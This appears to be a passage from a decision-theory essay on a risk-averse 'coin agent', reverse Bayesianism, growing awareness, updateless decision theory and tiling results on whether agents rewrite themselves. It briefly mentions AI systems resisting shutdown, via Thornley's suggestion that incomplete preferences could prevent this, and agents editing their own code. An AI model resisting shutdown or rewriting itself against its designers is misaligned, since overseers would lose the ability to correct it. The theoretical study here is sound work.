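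But keeping the old relative probabilities doesn't preserve the old plan. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent then learns that there had been a 40% chance that the dealer would cancel the toss and pay the agent $100. By reverse Bayesianism, the chances before the toss were 30% for tails, 30% for heads and 40% for cancellation.

| Plan | Chance of at least $100 | Chance of $300 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
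| "A on heads" | 100% | 30% | 118 |
| "B on heads" | 85% | 45% | 112.75 |

Under the whole-tree rule, the agent should now take A, even though it learned nothing new about A, B, heads or tails and the cancellation didn't happen. The chance of cancellation made a payoff of at least $100 more likely overall, and r(p) = p² gives extra weight to making a decent outcome certain. The best plan changes once the chance of cancellation exceeds 3/11 (about 27%). For an expected utility maximiser, a new branch of this kind never changes the comparison between A and B.

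Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had already considered other explanations, such as a warm friendship, and the suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to those as well. A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, first becoming aware of the party and then revising the old probabilities in light of it. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, because you receive no further evidence.

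The coin agent could be in a similar position when the stranger makes an offer. Someone who unexpectedly wants to buy B may know something about the second coin. If the agent had never considered that the coin might be biased, the offer could change its estimate of B's odds as well as add an option. The thresholds above all assume that the offer carries no such information.

### Can any plan survive a discovery?

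Expected utility maximisers also have to abandon plans when their awareness grows. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, studies agents that make discoveries over many periods and know that they will. These agents cannot write a complete plan that is sure to remain best at every later point. They are dynamically consistent only looking forward. After a discovery, an agent may change course while still holding that its original plan was right given what it knew at the time.

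Vierø describes an agent's preferences as depending on what the agent is aware of. Gustafsson instead takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two prospects a certain way if one were to compare them. This suggests that the coin agent was already disposed, on reaching heads, to rank $80 above B, even though nobody had mentioned $80. The stranger gave it a new option but did not change its preferences. On this view, an agent that responds to a surprise has not rewritten its preferences.

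Surprises also matter to the choice between separability and dynamic consistency that the coin agent faces under Hammond's result. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) describes the same choice for agents that dislike unknown odds. Hill (2013) argues that dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies that the agent itself envisages and plans for, not those a theorist picks out. On that reading, an agent can keep both principles without maximising expected utility. This seems a good defence of an agent that meets the stranger, since it had no plan for that meeting to break. It is a much weaker defence of the agent in the original coin example, which knows about the dealer's swap before the toss.

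### Planning for surprises in general

An agent that has met surprises before has reason to expect more of them, even if it can't describe them. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that it add to its list of possibilities a "catch-all" that stands for whatever it has left out. In their example, a policymaker who is considering cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might give the catch-all a negative value because the unforeseen effects of big new technologies have often been bad. Karni and Vierø (2014) likewise model agents that assign a probability and a utility to consequences that they can't yet imagine and that may not exist.

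The coin agent can use a catch-all to decide whether a literal lock is worth having. Suppose it thinks that, if the coin lands heads, there is a 20% chance of an unforeseen offer as good as $300.

| Arrangement | What the agent does after heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Literal lock | Keeps B whatever happens | 168.75 |
| No lock | Takes the offer if it comes, otherwise A | 172 |
| Whole-tree rule | Takes the offer if it comes, otherwise B | 192 |

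If the chance of such an offer is above about 17%, the agent should refuse a literal lock even if the lock is free. Steele and Stefánsson report a similar idea from the economist Evan Piermont, who uses it to detect whether people expect their awareness to grow. People who expect this will pay to delay choosing between plans, even when every plan they can think of is already available. An agent that buys a literal lock does the opposite, paying to settle the choice early.

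Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that it is rational to bind a later self that knows more. Suppose you want to go to the beach, but you suspect that you have forgotten about some kind of weather, and you predict that you would rather stay at home once you remembered it. You could pay to make sure that you go, but they think this would usually be a mistake, because you would be paying to act on less information. They contrast this with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers. Binding his later self can make sense because that self may have forgotten something important.

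Steele and Stefánsson's principle applies when an agent gains awareness and nothing else changes, so it doesn't count against every lock that the coin agent might use. After heads, the agent has learned how the coin landed, but it was aware of heads all along and knew exactly what it would want then. It can consistently bind itself against that foreseen change and still leave itself free to act on discoveries. Deleting the key for A achieves part of this, since it blocks one foreseen option and nothing else. The agent would also need a whole-tree rule for the remaining options, or the stranger could buy B for $76.

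The principle does not apply if the agent expects something, such as a mind-altering drug, to interfere with its thinking as its awareness grows. Tampering with a program's records would presumably count too. A programmer who expects more attacks than genuine surprises may reasonably prefer the literal rule, and accept that the agent will sometimes turn down a good offer.

### Replanning from what remains

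An agent that maximises expected utility can handle any surprise more simply, by forgetting the old tree and choosing the best of its remaining options. Suppose its utility equals dollars and the stranger offers x for B. If it considers only what remains, it sells for anything above $150. It gets the same answer if it reasons from before the toss, because the $300 on tails adds the same amount whether it sells or keeps B. It doesn't have to decide whether the offer was certain or unlikely. A false message about tails can't mislead it, and a dealer gains nothing by giving A a new name.

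This is a strong argument for rewriting the risk preferences of an agent that will work in unpredictable conditions. Unlike a rewritten agent, a locked agent in those conditions needs accurate records of what could have happened and a rule for fitting new discoveries into them.

Surprises can still lead the rewritten agent into a sure loss. Suppose it holds B after heads and sells it to a dealer for $151. A collector then announces that she will pay $200 to whoever holds B, so the agent buys B back from the dealer for $190. Then the collector withdraws her offer. The agent holds B again and is $39 poorer, however the second coin lands. Each trade maximised its expected utility given what it believed at the time. Its loss is excusable for the same reason as the coin agent's, since it did not know what was coming.

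An expected utility maximiser can also lose to a bookmaker when it does expect a surprise. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that, once it has remembered the missing kind of weather, it will be exactly 50% confident of sunshine. If it also thinks now that sunshine would be 60% likely in that case, its present beliefs don't match the ones it predicts. Steele and Stefánsson describe a series of bets that each look fair to the agent when offered but together guarantee a loss. With these numbers and $1 stakes, the agent loses 5 cents whatever happens. It can avoid such losses only if its beliefs now match those it expects to have when it is more aware. The axioms of expected utility theory, which govern preferences at a single time, do not guarantee that.

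An agent that replans also needs new probabilities, and Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of rationality determines what those should be after the agent becomes aware of something new. The rewritten agent can ignore tails, but it still has to work out what the stranger's offer implies about B.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley has argued that options an agent doesn't know about put no pressure on it to change its preferences. The argument concerns agents with incomplete preferences, but it also applies to the coin agent. If the agent knows that a better option will be available, it can plan to take that option, so it loses nothing. If it doesn't know, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Thornley compares the second case to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

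One objection is that an agent can look ahead carefully and still not know which offers it will receive. Thornley answers by putting that uncertainty into the decision tree. An agent that thinks a trade has a 50% chance of coming up can decide now what it would do if offered the trade, and value its present options accordingly. The coin agent's threshold of 150 − 25π dollars is an example. This handles any offer the agent can describe. For offers it can't describe, it would need something like a catch-all, and would then be only partly aware of them.

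The first half of the dilemma also assumes that an aware agent can carry out its plan, but the coin agent can't rely on doing so unless it has a lock or a whole-tree rule.

The second half leaves out what an agent may learn later. Suppose the executor turns down $1,000 for B and the agent then reads the log. It sees what the literal rule cost it and may expect similar offers in future. That gives it a reason to change something, most obviously the fallback rule. A whole-tree rule would have accepted the $1,000 without any change to r(p) = p².

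Pressure can also come from a developer or a training process, which may penalise losses that the agent never notices. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could change a short-sighted agent's preferences for this reason, but points out that the designer doesn't have to. Thornley thinks developers may have good reason to keep some preferences incomplete, because that could help to make AI systems that don't resist shutdown. A developer who saw the coin agent refusing good offers would have a similar choice. Changing r to r(p) = p would make the agent sell B for anything above $150. Changing only the fallback rule would make it sell at a price between $125 and $150, depending on the probability the developer had told it to assign to such offers. It would still take the sure $100 whenever A and B came up on their own.

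## Can an agent follow a plan it never made?

An agent that uses the whole-tree rule doesn't need to have made a plan. Updateless choice applies the same idea to every decision. At each point, the agent works out which policy was best from a fixed earlier standpoint, then does its part of that policy. (A policy is a plan written as a rule that pairs every possible observation with an action.)

In the original coin tree, the standpoint is the moment before the toss and the observation is heads, so the agent keeps B without a lock. If someone restored it from a backup after the toss, it would still keep B, provided it had an accurate description of the tree.

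### Wei Dai's two posts

The idea grew out of a doubt about the axiom of independence. A common defence of it is that only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what an agent wants in this one. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that this defence fails when an agent is unsure where or when it is, because all the places and times it might be in are actual.

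Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives you vaccine A, and the second gives you vaccine B. The third gives you A if you are the original and B if you are the copy. Exactly one vaccine works, you have no idea which, and you want at least one of you to get it. The copy will reason as you do and press the same button, so the first two buttons each give a 50% chance of success, while the third guarantees it. But you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy, so the third button looks to you like an even mixture of the first two, and independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either.

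Expected utility theory can recommend the third button if the outcomes are described as "at least one of us is immune" and "neither of us is". Dai argued that the calculation then doesn't use the probability of being in one room or the other. Vladimir Nesov went further in his reply, arguing that independence is only an approximation for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with one another.

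Two months later, Dai described a design now known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. It has a list of programs that might be its universe, and preferences about how they run. It finds every place where one of those programs would call it with that input, then picks the output that makes those programs, taken together, run the way it most prefers. It never sets the probability of a program to zero.

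Dai's first test was counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov invented. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for the $100 the agent is holding. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse after heads, because paying gets it nothing. Dai's agent pays, because a policy of paying leaves it with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

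An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. If the first ball is red, the agent therefore answers 4/9 for the second, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

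### Garrabrant's argument

Dai's agent pays the predictor and still maximises expected utility. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, thinks the discovery of updateless choice should have led people to question expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment in which he writes that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

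In Hammond's proof, that assumption is separability. Garrabrant adds that an agent able to edit its own code would want to drop it. For instance, before a counterfactual mugging begins, the agent would rather be one that pays. Once it finished improving itself, it would have rejected a premise that the case for expected utility depends on. He concludes only that rational agents don't need a utility function, not that they can't have one.

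His main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who have to decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. However, Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. If the offer comes, they will certainly go. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where it does.

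Garrabrant gives no figures, but the ones below fit the story. His rule takes a geometric average of people's expected ratings. If Alice and Bob count equally, it ranks plans by her expected rating multiplied by his.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 18.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

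Mixing both cities with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference, which violates independence. A bookmaker might hope to profit from this. Suppose the couple starts with the plan "otherwise Boston" and pays a penny to change it to "otherwise Atlanta". If the offer doesn't come, the bookmaker invites them to pay another penny to change back. A couple that looked only at the cities still available would prefer Boston, 8 to 6, and pay. They would end up with the same outcome as under their original plan, but one penny poorer if the offer came and two pennies poorer if it didn't.

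Garrabrant's couple refuses the second trade. They still judge the whole policy, which scores 18.48 against 17.6, so they are happy to go to Atlanta. Garrabrant then supposes that the couple accepts the California job without ever discussing the other cities, and the employer withdraws the offer overnight. They can ask what they would have planned had they considered this possibility beforehand, then follow that plan and go to Atlanta.

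The answer depends on when "beforehand" was. With these ratings, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California was above 25%. They should go to Boston if we judge from the previous year, when Bob had perhaps a 10% chance of the job, but to Atlanta if we judge from the day after the interview.

Like Machina's mother, the couple is also an easier case than the coin agent, because two people have competing claims. Garrabrant thinks one person can be fair to different kinds of preference in the same way, but the coin agent has only one kind, for dollars. Its closest equivalent to Alice and Bob is its possible selves, who end up with different amounts, and r(p) = p² gives extra weight to the poorer ones. Someone who shares Gustafsson's view of sunk costs will say that selves who never existed have no claim on anything.

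### Updateless choice without a violation of independence

Counterfactual mugging doesn't violate independence, though it too can look like a violation. The agent prefers keeping $100 to losing it, but prefers losing it once the tails branch is added. Independence only applies when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, and here the tails branch differs between them: the agent gets $10,000 on tails if it would pay on heads, and nothing otherwise. In the coin tree, the tails branch is the same for both options, because the agent gets $300 on tails whatever it would have done on heads.

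The two features are separate, and an agent can have either one without the other. In the table below, utility equals dollars.

| Agent | Asked for $100 by the predictor | Offered A for B after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, considers only what remains | Refuses | Keeps B |
| Expected utility, updateless | Pays | Keeps B |
| r(p) = p², considers only what remains | Refuses | Swaps |
| r(p) = p², updateless | Pays | Keeps B |

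One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes a similar objection to its use of UDT, arguing that an agent that follows a good policy may seem to violate independence in a single choice but can still obey the axiom when it ranks policies. This seems correct. Updateless choice defeats the argument for independence that relies on separability, but it gives no reason to violate the axiom, so an agent needs some other reason to have r(p) = p².

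Dai's design allows such an agent. In the general version, the agent's utility function applies to the whole list of program histories and needn't be a sum over separate programs. If the coin tree is treated as four equally likely programs, "B on heads" yields $300, $300, $300 and $0, and "A on heads" yields $300, $300, $100 and $100. The design lets the agent assign a utility of 168.75 to the first list and 150 to the second.

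The agent uses expected utility only when it can't work out which list its output would produce. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved the problem of mathematical uncertainty. In a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai said the problem was still open, as far as Dai knew.

The coin agent would have to give up one of Dai's shortcuts, though. *Towards a New Decision Theory* lets the agent ignore any program its output can't affect. The coin agent's choice after heads can't affect what tails pays, but the agent would swap B for A if it ignored tails.

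### Where should the standpoint be?

Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* dislikes resolute choice because it requires the agent to fix its strategy at a special time. In a textbook problem, that time is the start of the game, but an agent in the world has no obvious starting point. Updateless choice removes the act of commitment, but it still needs a set of starting beliefs from which to judge policies. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, accepts in *Coherent Care* that this is a "real cost". The more orthodox theories he compares it with need only the agent's present beliefs.

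This drawback is often small for an expected utility maximiser. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with another counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails, and the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the practice tosses don't matter and the agent should always pay. The agent therefore uses its evidence as usual unless its choice would affect what happens in other branches.

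The coin agent doesn't have this safeguard. Suppose the first coin in its tree may be biased, and the agent sees a thousand practice tosses, 90% of them heads. Evaluated after those tosses, "A on heads" is worth 102 and "B on heads" is worth 90.75, so the agent should take A. A is better whenever the chance of heads is above 80%.

Now suppose the agent evaluates its policies from the standpoint it had before the practice tosses, when every bias seemed equally likely and the average chance of heads was 50%. Any plan to take A after some results and B after others is worth less than taking B every time, so the agent keeps B even after seeing 900 heads. From this standpoint, the best policy depends only on the average chance of heads the agent started with, which the practice tosses don't change.

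This lets an early mistake last indefinitely. If the agent started out with an average chance of 90% for no good reason, it would take A even after a million tosses had shown the coin to be fair. The same mistaken belief wouldn't affect an expected utility maximiser here, because its choice between A and B after heads doesn't depend on how likely heads was.

A very early standpoint can also remove the agent's caution about small sums. Mu and colleagues showed that uncertainty about the rest of one's wealth can make B better than A for anyone who prefers more money to less. For most agents, that uncertainty shrinks as they learn how rich they are. But an updateless agent that fixed its standpoint before learning this would still have to consider every level of wealth it might have had. If those levels were spread widely enough, taking B at every level would be a better policy than taking A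 at every level, even though the agent now knows exactly how much it has.

Mathematical facts make the choice of standpoint even harder. Suppose a calculation replaces the first coin, and "heads" means that the trillionth digit of π is odd. The agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. If its standpoint comes before the calculation, "tails" had an even chance, so the agent keeps B. If its standpoint already includes all of mathematics, "tails" was never possible, so the agent takes A. One of the main philosophical problems Demski lists for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the starting beliefs should include.

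### Can the standpoint move?

One remedy is to let the agent move its standpoint forward as it learns, but if it moves past the toss, it will want A. It needs a rule for which discoveries count, and Martín Soto argues in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no single rule works for every set of beliefs an agent might have. Letting an action depend on new information helps the agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. The agent has to weigh the benefit against the risk using its existing beliefs, which may be poor.

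Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own decision theory prompted Dai's, objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. For them, learning means reacting to news as their past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the past self still has to decide how much to react. The coin agent seems to support Soto, because after its practice tosses it has learned the coin's bias, yet its past self wants it not to act on what it learned.

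Soto is more concerned with how updateless agents would treat one another. Take two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one driver expects the other to give way to anyone who never swerves, the best policy is never to swerve. If both reason like this from their own starting beliefs, they crash. Each could have avoided the crash by responding to the other's decision, but each had concluded beforehand that responding would be a weakness.

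One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on calculations but not on observations. In the π example, this agent would take A. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be sharply distinguished, and that other agents would respect the distinction if they could gain by ignoring it.

Demski offers two more flexible versions. In one, often called open-minded updatelessness, the agent can revise its starting beliefs as its understanding grows. In the other, which builds on Garrabrant's geometric rule, some facts count as bearing on what the agent cares about. An agent might refuse to pay the predictor because it cares about the world it is actually in, and the coin's result helps determine which world that is. The agent updates in the ordinary way if every fact counts like this and is fully updateless if none does. Demski says this version isn't completely worked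 out. For the coin agent, the designer would have to decide whether the toss is such a fact, and that decision alone would determine whether the agent keeps B.

### One choice at a time, or all at once

Dai's 2009 agent chose an action for its current input and predicted its other actions. Demski and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it will press red, and may get $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

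The coin agent can get stuck in the same way without losing its memory. Suppose a fair coin toss pays nothing, and the agent chooses between A and B after either result.

| Policy | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| A on both sides | 100 |
| B on both sides | 75 |
| A on one side, B on the other | 68.75 |

If the agent expects to take B on tails, then on heads B scores 75 and A scores 68.75, so it takes B. The same reasoning applies on tails. Expecting to take B therefore leads the agent to take B, although taking A on both sides is worth 25 more. An expected utility maximiser can't settle on the worse plan this way in this tree, because its best choice on heads doesn't depend on what it would do on tails.

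The coin agent therefore has to compare whole policies, and Demski and colleagues think no powerful agent could realistically choose everything in one big computation. A locked agent has to search for its plan only once. An updateless agent can also search once and store the result, and it needs no lock because it will still agree with the result later. If it repeats a rough search at each choice instead, two searches may produce different plans and leave it with a mixture, which in the table is worth less than either consistent policy.

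Choosing a whole policy at once can even leave an agent worse off, depending on how it treats predictions. In an example from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, an agent takes one box or two, the second of which is empty, and gets $100 if a predictor foresaw that it would take one. It can also let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

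An agent that makes these choices separately can take one box, bet that the predictor was right and collect $125. But suppose an agent chooses the whole plan at once and treats the prediction as already fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. It can't settle on the $125 plan, because if the predictor expects one box, taking two and betting against the predictor would pay $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which averages $75. UDT can pick the $125 plan because it treats the prediction as depending on the policy.

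### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

An agent that changed its own risk preferences wouldn't need a lock or a standpoint, so it matters whether an updateless agent would want to change them. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent isn't motivated to change it over time. Demski and colleagues prove several tiling results for UDT, though they present them as mathematical sketches.

The simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. It then takes three steps.

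1. Take any policy that includes editing the agent's own code.
2. Some other policy behaves identically from the outside without the edit. It pretends to make the edit, then does whatever the edited agent would have done.
3. By fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself.

Demski and colleagues state all their theorems for expected utility maximisers. But this proof uses expected utility only to compare policies, so the result extends to any agent that ranks identical behaviour as equally good, including the coin agent. If the coin agent is already updateless, it gains nothing from changing r(p) = p² to r(p) = p or from a lock, because it could behave the same way without either. This doesn't imply that the agent would resist a change, since it could be indifferent.

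The authors don't find this theorem very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. Their more ambitious theorem covers agents that choose one action at a time and don't know exactly what they will do later. It allows only edits that change a single response, and it needs several further assumptions. One is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which the authors compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by letting the agent be wrong, as long as its error averages out to zero as it learns.

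Another assumption is that the best action at each point, considered separately, is also part of the best combination. This fails for the coin agent in the tree where it has a choice whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it were stuck on B in both cases, it would edit itself before the toss to take A in both, and gain 25. For an expected utility maximiser, the assumption mostly rules out odd cases with predictors or memory loss. But it can fail for the coin agent in a tree with one coin and two choices, so the more realistic theorem is much less reassuring for that agent.

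Fairness is also a strong assumption. It rules out charging an agent for how it thinks, which is what a bill for computing time does. Finding the best policy can take far more computing with r(p) = p² than with r(p) = p. If the extra computing would cost the agent more than it would lose through its successor's choices, even an updateless agent has a reason to rewrite its risk preferences.
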